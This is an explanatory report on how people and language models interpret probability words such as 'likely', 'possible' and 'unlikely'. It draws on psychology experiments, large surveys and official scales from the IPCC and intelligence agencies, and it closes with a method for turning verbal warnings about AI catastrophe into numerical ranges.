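If words such as "likely" have thresholds, an experiment can at least compare them. In *How many kinds of reasoning?*, Lassiter and Goodman (2012) asked people to assume that the premises of short arguments about animals were true, then say whether they agreed with the conclusions. One such argument is that cows and seals have a certain enzyme, so it is likely that horses have it. Other versions replaced "likely" with "possible", "plausible", "probable", "certain" or "necessary", or left it out. The researchers analysed answers from 485 native speakers of English, who judged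 21 arguments each. When the premises did not logically guarantee the conclusion, participants accepted 82 percent of the conclusions with "plausible" and 41 percent of those with "necessary".

Psychologists had taken these differences as evidence for two processes of reasoning, one for judging what is plausible and one for judging what must follow. Lassiter and Goodman explain them with a single scale of probability. In their model, if the premises give the conclusion a probability *p*, people accept it with a given word at a rate of *p* to the power α, apart from a small share of random answers. Each word has its own α, and a higher α means that people accept the conclusion less often at any given *p* between 0 and 1. The choice of word has a large effect in the middle of the scale but none at *p* = 1.

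The table gives the fitted α for each word as a multiple of the value for a conclusion with no added word. The last column ignores random answers and applies the model to a conclusion that half the participants would accept with no added word.

| Word in the conclusion | Relative α | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---:|---:|
| possible | 0.20 | 87% |
| plausible | 0.24 | 85% |
| probable | 0.44 | 74% |
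| likely | 0.48 | 72% |
| no added word | 1.00 | 50% |
| certain | 1.37 | 39% |
| necessary | 1.38 | 38% |

The near-synonyms "probable" and "likely" have similar thresholds. Both require a lower probability than a plain assertion that horses have the enzyme, and a much lower one than "certain".

The experiment measures each word only relative to the plain conclusion, so the results do not show where the thresholds lie on the scale from 0 to 1. Half the participants would accept "likely" at a probability of about 0.24 if α for the plain conclusion is 1, but at about 0.62 if α is 3. Lassiter and Goodman caution that the acceptance rates for plain conclusions are not estimates of the conclusions' true probability.

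The smooth curves don't refute the one-half rule either. Even if everyone used a cut-off of exactly ½, acceptance would rise gradually from one argument to the next if people disagreed about how probable it was that horses have the enzyme. The experiment gives good evidence about the order of the words but very little about where any threshold lies.

### What contrast sets cost

The simplest version of the theory by Cariani and colleagues compares each proposition with its negation, which gives the one-half rule. To explain how the Warriors can be likely to win with a 49 percent chance, they instead let the context supply several contrasting propositions, one for each rival team. The Warriors are then likely to win because their chance is higher than each rival's 3 percent, however many rivals there are.

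They acknowledge that this change makes the logic of "likely" much weaker. "Rain is likely" no longer entails "Rain is more likely than no rain". Suppose the chance of rain is 40 percent, the chances of snow, fog and sunshine are 20 percent each, and only one of the four will occur. Rain is likely compared with each of the others, but there is a 60 percent chance that it won't rain.

The change also gives up the most attractive result of the one-half rule, that an event and its negation can't both be likely. If we ask whether the Warriors will win and compare them with each rival, they are likely to win. But if we ask whether they will fail to win, the natural comparison is with their winning, and they are also likely to fail because 51 percent is more than 49.

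If "likely" means likely compared with the alternatives, an inference that did much to discredit Kratzer's early ranking theory may also fail. The inference is that if A is at least as likely as B, and B is likely, then A is likely. Suppose Dora has a 40 percent chance of winning the game show, and there is a 45 percent chance that her train home will be late. The late train is more likely than the win, but only the win counts as likely, because it is compared with a win for each rival, while a late train is compared with a punctual one. With a fixed threshold, the inference always holds, even if the threshold is below one half.

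A defender can reduce these problems by requiring the contrast set to stay fixed throughout an argument. When someone asks whether rain is more likely than no rain, "no rain" becomes one of the alternatives, and rain with a probability of 40 percent no longer counts as likely. That would explain why the inference seems valid in isolation, since "rain" and "no rain" are then the obvious alternatives. The explanation is plausible, but it means that some of the entailments on Yalcin's list hold only while the alternatives stay fixed, so they don't follow from the meaning of "likely" alone.

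### Raffles with the same chance of winning

Psychologists had collected evidence about rival outcomes well before semanticists took up contrast sets. In the first experiment in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998), participants imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a charity raffle, a 23.9 percent chance of winning. Five other guests held the remaining 67 tickets, split 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 in one version and 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5 in the other.

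The researchers asked everyone how likely they would be to win. One group of 96 answered on a verbal scale from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). Their average was 6.1 when the rivals were evenly matched and 5.3 when one rival held 52 tickets. Another 96 answered in percentages, scored in tens, and their averages of 3.3 and 3.1 were not significantly different. (A verbal score of 6.1 doesn't mean 61 percent, because the points on the verbal scale do not correspond to particular probabilities.)

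Both versions had six ticket holders, so a threshold that depends only on the number of outcomes can't explain the shift. Contrast sets predict its direction, because the holder of 21 tickets has more than anyone else in one version but fewer than a rival with 52 in the other. They also fit the lack of a shift in the percentages, because the contrast set affects whether an outcome counts as likely but not its probability.

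Windschitl and Wells prefer a psychological explanation. They distinguish slow reasoning that follows rules, such as dividing 21 by 88, from quick associative judgements, which compare an outcome with the most likely alternative. They think that a verbal scale reflects more of these quick judgements and that asking for a percentage prompts people to calculate.

One objection was that participants might have added up the tickets wrongly, so a second experiment used numbers too small for that mistake. In its scenario, a girl takes a cookie without looking from a jar with two chocolate-chip cookies and seven others. The others are either seven different kinds or all oatmeal. On the verbal scale, the average for drawing chocolate chip was 4.2 with seven different kinds and 3.1 with oatmeal. The averages for percentages were 2.5 and 2.4. The shift was significantly larger on the verbal scale than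 on the numerical one, unlike in the raffle.

In a third experiment, participants judged how likely it was that Randy, a student who cleans 30 of 50 classrooms each week, had cleaned a particular room. Their average rating on a 21-point verbal scale was 13.9 when four other students cleaned 7, 5, 5 and 3 rooms, and 11.9 when one other student cleaned 20. In both versions, Randy's chance is 60 percent and he cleans more rooms than anyone else, so he is likely to have cleaned the room under both the one-half rule and the contrast-set account. Neither explains why the rating was lower in the second version. Strong rivals apparently make an outcome feel less certain even when they don't affect whether it counts as likely.

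The effect also appears when people aren't asked to choose a probability word. Participants saw a map that gave their town a 27 percent chance of being hit by a hurricane. They were more concerned when the map divided the remaining risk among six stretches of coast than when it gave one stretch 70 percent and another 3 percent (7.0 against 6.1 on a nine-point scale). They were equally inclined to leave town in both cases.

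Another 80 participants chose between two raffles for a $20 prize, each with 25 places. In one raffle, another entrant had taken seven places. About 65 percent chose the other raffle, and some of them wrote that they would have a better chance there. They were wrong, because the chance of winning was the same in both.

Windschitl and Weber found that how certain people feel about an event can vary even when they know its exact probability. In an example described by Windschitl and Wells, a doctor tells a traveller that she has a 30 percent chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Participants were more certain that she would catch it if she was going to India than if she was going to Hawaii.

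These results make it unwise to treat every shift on a verbal scale as evidence about meaning. They don't show, however, that people who call the Warriors likely winners are making a mistake. People who judge "A and B" more likely than A usually see the problem when someone points it out. But if we remind Clara that 51 percent is more than 49, she can agree and explain that she meant the Warriors had a better chance than any other team. She has made no error about probability, so contrast sets seem to explain her remark better.

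### Likely amounts

In the examples so far, the favourite was always the most probable single outcome. Teigen and colleagues found that when people describe quantities, such as costs or sea levels, they can call an outcome likely even if it isn't the most probable one. In one experiment, participants saw a bell-shaped graph of the possible costs of a road in Norway and judged whether various cost ranges were likely.

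| Cost in millions of pounds | Probability on the graph | Participants who called it likely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less than 80 | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 90 to 120 | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| 100 to 110 | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| More than 130 | 18.0% | 28.1% |

Each of the four ranges has a probability below one half, but no participant said that all four were "not likely". Participants called the narrow middle range "likely" far more often than either end of the graph, although it was slightly less probable than each end.

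The difference was larger in an experiment about rising sea levels. The middle range, from 100 to 109 centimetres, had a probability of 15 percent, and the ranges above and below it had about 42 percent each. Participants rated their agreement that each range was likely on a five-point scale, and agreement was stronger for the middle range (4.20) than for the lower (3.38) or higher (3.52) range. A probability threshold doesn't explain these ratings, because any threshold low enough to include 15 percent would also include 42 percent. A contrast set containing these three ranges doesn't explain them either, because the middle range is the least probable of the three.

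The one-half rule does not seem to explain participants' answers, even if they misjudged the probabilities. When asked what figures experts would give for the three ranges of sea level, they gave averages of 50 percent for the middle, 49 for the lower and 46 for the higher, which add up to about 145 percent. Thinking that the middle range had an even chance would make it less surprising that they called it likely, but they were much less willing to call the other two ranges likely, despite giving them almost the same probability.

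Misreading the graph can't be the whole explanation either. In another version of the exam study, participants saw the scores of 100 students. The most common score was 7, with 25 students, followed by 6, with 20. About 65 percent of participants called a score of 7 likely, and 72 percent called a 6 likely. Another 25 students had scores from 1 to 4, but only 20 percent of participants called a score in that range likely. Across both versions of the study, participants who correctly answered three factual questions about the graph judged "likely" in much the same way as those who made mistakes.

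Teigen and colleagues conclude that a likely amount is a typical or representative one. They doubt that this usage is simply a bias, because it was not consistently related to education or skill at reading graphs. Contrast sets would also have to change to fit their results, since a score of 6 can count as likely without being more likely than a score of 7.

One possible change is to compare outcomes of equal size and require a likely one to be more probable than average. The sea-level graph has thirteen bars, so the average bar has a probability of about 8 percent. The middle bar has 15 percent, and the other twelve average about 7. People who judge the height of the bars rather than their total area would call the middle likely and the ends not likely. This fits most of the results. But in one group of Norwegian students, 72 percent also called costs at the upper end of the road graph probable,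 perhaps because they expected public projects to run over budget.

If a forecaster says that rain is likely, the only alternative is no rain, and Teigen and colleagues accept that the chance may well be around 70 percent. But the probability of 5 millimetres of rain could be quite low even if the forecaster calls that amount likely, because "likely" may only mean that it is typical of the amounts expected. The same ambiguity could mislead someone planning the Norwegian road. A cost of £100 to £110 million is "likely" and a cost above £130 million is "not likely", but the higher cost is more probable.

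## What numbers do people hear in probability words?

When the only question is whether an event will happen, researchers can ask people what probability a word suggests. The answers show how well a listener can infer the probability a speaker had in mind. They can't settle whether "likely" has a number in its meaning, because people can also put numbers on things that aren't inherently numerical, as when they rate a film seven out of ten.

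### Surveys since the 1950s

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". According to an account quoted in Collins's *Words of estimative probability*, Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about a 65 percent chance. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates, they gave figures from 20 to 80 percent. In a 1964 essay, Kent called such phrases "words of estimative probability" and proposed a fixed range for each of the main ones, such as 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, for "probable".

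In 1990, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz brought together 20 studies of 52 expressions. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), they found broad agreement about most words, with the notable exception of "possible". The median answer for "possible" was 38.5 percent, and the middle half of the answers covered 42.7 points, from about 17 to 60 percent. The median is misleading because the answers fell into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50 percent. Perhaps the first group took "possible" to mean any chance at all, and the second took it to mean that things could go either way.

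Informal surveys have often been small. Herbstritt (2020), in *Investigating the Language of Uncertainty*, traces a popular chart of such answers to 46 users of the website Reddit. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) is a much larger online quiz, in which people compared pairs of phrases and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 respondents. These are some of them:

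| Phrase | Median answer | Range from 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |

"Likely" and "probable" have the same median and range. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) studied 18 expressions in three ways and also found that phrases with "probable" matched those with "likely". Kent's range for "probable", 63 to 87 percent, is close to the answers people gave six decades later.

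People tend to hear "unlikely" as a stronger word than "likely." Their average answer for "unlikely" was 19 percent, which is 31 points below an even chance, while their average for "likely" was 72.6 percent, about 23 points above.

The respondents were volunteers, most of them native English speakers, and Thimons warns that they were unusually well educated. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than half of the estimates are multiples of ten, almost a third end in five, and one respondent in five rounded every answer, so a median of exactly 75 partly reflects rounding. Nationality made very little difference. Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as those of British respondents.

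### Typical values or thresholds?

The answers for most words cluster around one value and become rarer on both sides. Some researchers conclude that the meanings have the same shape, so that "Rain is likely" can be true to a degree. It might be completely true when the chance of rain is 75 percent, and less true at 60 or 95. The alternative is to keep the threshold from the degree account, so that "likely" is true of every chance above it, including 95 percent. The clustering then comes from how people choose their words.

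The two views differ on a forecaster who calls rain likely when she knows the chance is 99 percent. If "likely" has a typical value, her statement is close to false. If it has only a lower limit, her statement is true but less informative than it could have been.

The way people reason with "likely" is evidence that the word sets a lower limit on probability rather than indicating a typical value. If it is likely that a guest ordered salmon, it is likely that he ordered fish. Suppose the chance of salmon is 75 percent and the chance of fish is 99 percent. If "likely" indicated a typical value of 75 percent, it would be less true that he likely ordered fish than that he likely ordered salmon, yet nobody would reject the inference.

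Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, looked for an explanation of this clustering in an experiment on speakers rather than listeners. They showed 255 participants pictures of vases that held 100 red and black marbles, in every proportion from none to all red. Each participant saw 25 vases and completed the sentence "If you randomly take a marble from this vase, ______ that it is red" without using numbers. The researchers analysed 26 phrases and found much the same clustering as in the surveys.

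Their model starts with a listener who takes words literally. On hearing a word, this listener treats every number of red marbles that makes the word true as equally probable. The speaker wants the listener to arrive at the right number, and so chooses word *m* for *t* red marbles with a probability proportional to

salience(*m*) × P(listener infers *t* from *m*)^λ.

Salience is how easily the word comes to mind. The exponent λ measures how strongly the speaker favours informative words.

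Here is a small version with three phrases of equal salience and λ = 1. "Possible" is true above 0 marbles, "likely" above 50 and "almost certain" above 90. A listener who hears "possible" has 100 numbers to choose from and gives each a probability of 1/100. For "likely" there are 50 numbers, at 1/50 each, and for "almost certain" ten, at 1/10 each. With 70 red marbles, only the first two phrases are true, so the speaker says "likely" with probability (1/50) / (1/50 + 1/100), or two-thirds. The same calculation gives the other figures:

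| Red marbles | Says "possible" | Says "likely" | Says "almost certain" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 95 | 8% | 15% | 77% |

"Likely" is as true of 95 marbles as of 70, but speakers rarely use it for 95 because a better phrase is available. So although the word's meaning sets only a lower limit, people mostly use it for a middle range of probabilities.

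In this small version, every number from 51 to 90 counts equally and all others are excluded. Van Tiel and colleagues make the cutoffs gradual by assuming that people misjudge the number of marbles, and they measured those errors with another 50 participants. A larger vocabulary also narrows the range, since phrases such as "very likely" cover part of it.

In the rival lexicon, each word has a typical number *p* and a width *d*. The word's degree of truth at *t* marbles is exp(−((*t* − *p*)/*d*)²). If "likely" had a typical number of 75 and a width of 20, it would be completely true at 75 marbles and 0.37 true at 95.

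They fitted both lexicons to data from 195 participants and used them to predict the words of the other 60. Typical values with a strategic speaker predicted best. Thresholds with a strategic speaker were 6.4 points behind on the measure of predictive accuracy, but the standard error of that difference was 8.0, so the two were effectively tied. Thresholds did badly only when the model assumed a speaker who aims to be truthful but not to inform the listener (63.2 points behind, with a standard error of 15.3).

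So the clustering doesn't count against thresholds. Thresholds also explain the salmon inference, so they seem the better account of "likely" when the question is whether an event will happen. But every marble in the experiment was red or black, so the results can't explain why people call the middle of a range of costs likely when its probability is low.

### Learning a speaker's habits

If listeners reason about the words a speaker didn't choose, they need some idea of that speaker's vocabulary. *I know what you're probably going to say* (Schuster and Degen, 2020) illustrates this with three imaginary speakers who all say "It will probably snow".

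| Speaker | Lower limit for "probably" | Lower limit for "almost certainly" | Likely interpretation of "probably" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 90% | 60–90% |
| B | 75% | 95% | 75–95% |
| C | 75% | 95%, but avoids the phrase | 75–100% |

B and C mean the same thing by every word. But C hardly ever says "almost certainly", so a listener can't infer an upper limit on the probability when C doesn't say it.

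In their first experiment, 420 participants saw a gumball machine with varying proportions of blue and orange gumballs and a child who asked for one of the colours. Participants divided 100 points among two possible replies by an adult and "something else". They expected "You might get a blue one" over a wider range of proportions when the other reply was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one". How people expect a word to be used thus depends on which other words are available, as the threshold model predicts.

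In later experiments, Schuster and Degen briefly exposed participants to a cautious or a confident speaker. Participants changed both the words they expected from that speaker and the probabilities they took the words to convey. In the best-fitting model, listeners revised their beliefs about both the speaker's limits and which words the speaker prefers. This suggests that colleagues who talk every day can learn how each other use these words, but someone who reads a single sentence in a stranger's report has no chance to do so.

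### When the speaker is unsure of the probability

So far the speaker has known the probability or had a good look at the marbles, but for many events nobody knows the probability. Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, borrow an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Eric has seen his son Liem wear green on 500 of 800 days, and Liem's friend Madeleine has seen him wear green on 5 of 8. Both proportions are 62.5 percent, but only Eric seems entitled to say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green. Madeleine should say it "might be probable" that he is.

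Herbstritt and Franke analyse such phrases with two thresholds. The inner word sets a threshold for the chance of the event, and the outer word sets one for how sure the speaker is that the chance passes the inner threshold.

Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each red or blue, and "likely" means a chance above one half. Ana draws four balls and sees three red ones, while Boris draws eight and sees six. If both began by treating every possible number of red balls as equally probable, then by Bayes' rule eight is the most probable number for both. Ana's probability that the urn has more than five red balls is 381/462, or about 82 percent, and Boris is certain of it because he has already seen six. If they put all the balls back, both can say that the next draw is likely to be red, but only Boris can be certain that red is likely.

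A phrase like "possibly likely" thus conveys both a chance and the quality of the evidence for it, so no single percentage can replace it. Simple words may carry some of the same information. Herbstritt and Franke think that if 5 of 8 balls drawn from an urn of 100 are red, it is appropriate to say that the next ball "might" be red, but that "will probably" becomes appropriate only after something like 50 red balls in 80.

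### Common events and severe ones

People also hear a higher probability in the same phrase when the event is common anyway, as Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed in 1986. The threshold account can explain this without any change in the phrase's meaning. If "likely" conveys only that the chance is above some limit, listeners have to estimate how far above from what they already know. They might take "Rain is likely" to mean 80 percent in a wet month and 55 percent in a desert. However, as in the earlier malaria example, background knowledge can influence people even when they have an exact number.

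People seem to hear a higher probability in the same phrase when the consequences are worse, as they did in three studies that Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011. Politeness may be one reason. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert found in 2006 that when a doctor says a patient will "possibly" develop a serious condition, people are more inclined to hear tact than uncertainty, and those who hear tact infer a higher risk.

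Severe events are usually rare, so the two influences can work against each other. Two readers who both understand the probability word in a warning about an unprecedented disaster could still take different numbers from it. One might settle on a low number because nothing like it has happened before, and the other on a high one because they assume the speaker is softening bad news.

### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

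Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities but direct attention differently, one to an event happening and the other to it not happening. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described an early experiment of his in which one forecaster says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 and another says it is "not quite certain". About two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two-thirds chose the first, whose phrase suggested a lower probability but directed attention to the price reaching $20.

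In the 1990s Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested this by asking people to complete sentences such as "It is possible that she will win, because ...". After "possible" or "some chance" people gave reasons why she might win, and after "doubtful" or "not certain" they gave reasons why she might not. They also found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although the two phrases suggested similar probabilities.

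When people describe a quantity, their choice of word also depends on where the value falls in its range. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the example of computer batteries that last from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. Asked how long a battery *will* last, people say 1.5 hours, and asked how long it *can* last, they say 3.5. They use "likely" for values in the middle, as they did with the costs of the Norwegian road. "The sea can rise by a metre" may therefore describe the top of the forecaster's range, and a reader who takes "can" to mean 40 or 50 percent would badly overestimate the probability of that rise.

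Even "certain", which should mark the top of the scale, does not always strengthen a claim. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the first, one speaker says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says "I am certain" that a different town is 50 miles away. The first speaker seemed more confident to 58 percent of participants. Saying that one is certain may suggest that someone disagrees, or that the claim is a matter of judgement. It can also make an exact figure sound like a minimum. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, while "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to all 600.

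### Official scales

Several institutions have followed Kent and officially assigned numerical ranges to probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale in its reports, US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British analysts use a "probability yardstick".

| Word | IPCC | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
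| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |

A 60 percent chance is "likely" on the American and British intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. At 10 percent, an IPCC author may write "unlikely", but American analysts must write "very unlikely" and British analysts must write "highly unlikely".

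The conflict arises partly because the IPCC sets only a lower limit for "likely," while the intelligence scales also set an upper one. On the IPCC's scale, an outcome with a 95 percent chance is both likely and very likely. The intelligence scales are closer to how a listener understands "likely" when they assume the speaker would have used a stronger word for a higher chance.

Kucharski's respondents gave "unlikely" a median of 20 percent, which is below the British band and at the bottom of the American one. They gave "realistic possibility" a median of 60 percent, although its official British meaning is 40 to 50 percent. Such readers would therefore tend to underestimate a risk that a British analyst following the yardstick called "unlikely" and overestimate one the analyst called a "realistic possibility."

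Publishing the scale does little to solve the problem, because readers rarely look at it. In an online survey by David Budescu and colleagues, participants clicked on the link to the table of meanings only about one time in eight. An earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, from 2009, compared three groups who read sentences from IPCC reports. One group had no guidance, another could consult the table, and a third saw the number beside the word, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". The third group's interpretations agreed best with the intended meanings.

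Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found the same with the ICD 203 scale and 924 participants. The participants either saw the range in brackets after the word, saw it when they moved the mouse over the word, had a link to the full table, or got no guidance. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. With the brackets, an average of 66 percent of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 32 percent without guidance.

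The word itself may make it harder for readers to agree on a probability. A 2021 comparison found that numbers alone produced as much agreement as words and numbers together, and that both produced more than words alone. This result doesn't support the common advice to print the two side by side, at least for conveying the probability.

Another option is to change the scale to fit how people already use the terms. Wintle and colleagues asked participants what range they would give each term and built scales from the answers. Such scales should cause fewer misunderstandings, but they can't draw fine distinctions where people have few words. Laypeople who were asked for phrases that would distinguish ten different surgical risks couldn't supply them. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent, so it applies to both a chance of one in 200 and a chance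 of one in a million. For a disaster that would kill many people, that difference could decide whether prevention is worth its cost.

### Language models as readers

People now also exchange these words with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of eleven words a number from 0 to 100, ten times per word. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and Mosteller and Youtz's participants put at about 37.

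The models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive words and negative words such as "unlikely". The excess was about 2 points greater for negative words, which was on the border of statistical significance, and there was no significant difference when the models had to explain their answers. The paper's abstract describes a systematic upward bias for negative words, but this is weak evidence that they pose a special problem. Petridis and colleagues call the result suggestive.

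The age of the human data also matters, as they acknowledge. If "likely" and "unlikely" were mirror images, their averages would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models, 85 in the older human data and 92 in Kucharski's newer survey. For this pair, more than half of the apparent gap between models and people may therefore be a gap between older and newer samples of people. This explanation doesn't work for "probable" and "improbable", which add up to about 85 in Kucharski's survey, close to the older figure of 84 and well below the models' 91.

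Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word represents. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. Asking for an explanation usually made answers steadier, but it sometimes led a model to a badly wrong answer. When asked about "almost certain", for example, one small model estimated how often anyone would type the exact text of the question, and answered 1 percent.

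These tests present words on their own. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem et al., 2024) put them into statements and found that seven of ten models gave them numbers much as people do. But the models gave the same word a higher number when they took the statement to be true, an effect that was much smaller in people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others, and that differences also appeared with gendered roles and Chinese contexts.

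A model that reads "likely" as people do may still use it differently in its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimates the probability that each of a model's phrases corresponds to, based on how often the answers containing it are correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the estimate was 74 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 36 percent for "very likely". For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, it was nearly 100 percent for "likely" and under 1 percent for "highly likely". The extreme values may come from phrases that the model seldom used, and both models are old. Still, the results suggest that a table of how models read probability words is a poor guide to how much confidence their own answers deserve.

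## How can a verbal warning about AI catastrophe be converted into a number?

Surveys show what number people typically attach to a word, but a reader of a warning about AI wants to know what probability its author had in mind. The meaning of some phrases narrows that probability considerably, while other phrases allow almost anything from 0 to 100 percent.

### What a ranking says about a probability

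Suppose a forecaster considers four possible effects of AI over the next fifty years, exactly one of which will happen: catastrophe, stagnation, slow progress or rapid progress. She ranks them from most to least likely, without ties, but gives no numbers.

| Place of catastrophe in the ranking | Its probability must be |
|---|---|
| First | above 25% |
| Second | below 50% |
| Third | below 33.3% |
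| Fourth | below 25% |

If catastrophe is ranked the most likely of the four outcomes, its probability must be above 25 percent, because otherwise the four would add up to less than 100 percent. If it is ranked second, its probability must be below 50 percent, because the first outcome is more likely and the two can't add up to more than 100 percent. It could even be close to zero, since the first outcome may be almost certain.

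Only a first-place ranking gives a useful lower limit on an outcome's probability, and that limit depends on the forecaster's list. If she had listed twenty outcomes, the one ranked first could have a probability as low as 5 percent. If her list left out a possible outcome, the probability could be even lower. "Likely" has the same weakness on the contrast-set account, where an outcome only has to be more probable than each alternative.

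Ranking combinations of outcomes narrows the possible numbers a little. Ana and Boris, the weather forecasters from the earlier example, agree that dry weather is more likely than "rainy or snowy" and that rain is more likely than snow. Dry weather must therefore have a probability above 50 percent, which leaves less than 50 percent for rain and snow together. Snow is the less likely of the two, so its probability is below 25 percent. But it could be 24 percent or 0.01 percent, and infinitely many probability measures fit the ranking. Ibeling and colleagues write that when there are finitely many possibilities, a language of comparisons "vastly underdetermines numerical content".

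"More likely than not" sets a lower limit of 50 percent only if we assume finite additivity. When we squared Ana's probabilities, dry weather still ranked above "rainy or snowy", but its value fell to 0.36, below one half. So anyone who thinks "likely" expresses only a ranking has to add an assumption before converting even this phrase into a percentage.

### Comparing a catastrophe with a raffle

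A forecaster can make a verbal warning about AI catastrophe much more informative by comparing the catastrophe with events whose probabilities everyone knows. If she thinks it is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die but less likely than heads on a fair coin, she puts its probability between one sixth and one half, or about 17 to 50 percent.

We can narrow this range with more comparisons, as far as the forecaster's judgement allows. We ask her whether catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a marked ticket at random from a raffle of 128 tickets, and change the number of marked tickets after each answer.

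| Marked tickets | Catastrophe is | Range left for catastrophe |
|---:|---|---:|
| 64 | less likely | below 50% |
| 32 | less likely | below 25% |
| 16 | more likely | 12.5–25% |
| 24 | more likely | 18.8–25% |
| 28 | less likely | 18.8–21.9% |
| 26 | less likely | 18.8–20.3% |
| 25 | more likely | 19.5–20.3% |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to less than one percentage point. A raffle with more tickets would allow further steps. For any two different probabilities, however close, some raffle has a chance of winning that falls between them, so a person who could answer every question of this kind would narrow the range to a single number.

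This method also works on the ranking view, because the forecaster only says "more likely" or "less likely". She regards all 128 tickets as equally likely to win, so any additive measure that fits her enlarged ranking must give each ticket 1/128. She ranks catastrophe as more likely than a win by one of 25 tickets and less likely than a win by one of 26, so the measure must put catastrophe between 25/128 and 26/128. However, the number comes from these new comparisons, which someone who had only called catastrophe "likely" might never have made.

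She might also be unable to make these comparisons. People can plausibly compare catastrophe with a coin toss without giving numbers, but it is less plausible that they can compare it with drawing a marked ticket when 25 of 128 are marked. She may be sure that catastrophe is more likely than drawing a marked ticket when 4 are marked, and less likely than drawing one when 64 are, but have no opinion about any number in between.

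Having no opinion about which of two events is more likely differs from finding them equally likely, and adding a marked ticket can show which is true of the forecaster. If she thought catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing one of 20 marked tickets, she would have to find it less likely than drawing one of 21. If she still has no opinion at 21, she did not judge the two equally likely at 20. We can represent her view with a set of probability measures that give catastrophe probabilities from about 3 to 50 percent. Eva (2023), in *Comparative Learning*, considers it at least coherent for someone to have an ordering like this with no numerical degrees of belief behind it. No amount of questioning would uncover a more exact figure for such a person.

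The method also assumes that her comparisons fit some probability function. Eva credits Icard with an argument that they always should, because otherwise someone could offer her a series of trades that she would accept one by one and end up worse off. Eva adds that arguments from accuracy support only weaker requirements, so the question is not settled. But someone who accepts that the raffle is fair and wants a number from it has little reason to reject additivity.

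### From a phrase to a range

For a warning that someone has already given in words, the conversion can go in five steps:

1. Settle what event the speaker means, by when it would happen and under what conditions.
2. Classify the phrase as a possibility, a likelihood, a comparison or a label on an organisation's own scale.
3. Work out what limits the meaning of the phrase puts on the probability, separately for each theory of that meaning.
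4. Narrow the limits only with evidence about the speaker and the intended audience.
5. Report the range that remains, and the assumption behind each end of it.

The theories in this report give the following limits for the third step. The right-hand column assumes that some additive measure fits the speaker's ranking.

| Phrase | If the word has a threshold of probability | If the word expresses only a ranking |
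|---|---|---|
| "possible", "cannot rule out" | Above 0, or no limit if live possibilities can have probability zero | No useful limit |
| "likely" | At or above a threshold from the context, perhaps 50% | Above 50% if it means "more likely than not"; above 1/*n* if it means "likeliest of *n* outcomes" and one of them must happen |
| "more likely than X" | Above the probability of X | Above the probability of X |
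| "low risk" | Below an upper limit from the context or the organisation's definition | Below whatever counts as not low |

Suppose Nadia, an AI researcher, says that a catastrophe is likely if companies automate AI research by 2030. When we ask what she means, she says a catastrophe would be a billion deaths by 2040, and the alternatives she has in mind are limited harm and no serious harm. She adds that she thinks a catastrophe is less likely than drawing a marked ticket from a hundred tickets of which 80 are marked. Her probability is therefore between 50 and 80 percent if "likely" means "more likely than not", or between 33 and 80 percent if it only means "more likely than either alternative".

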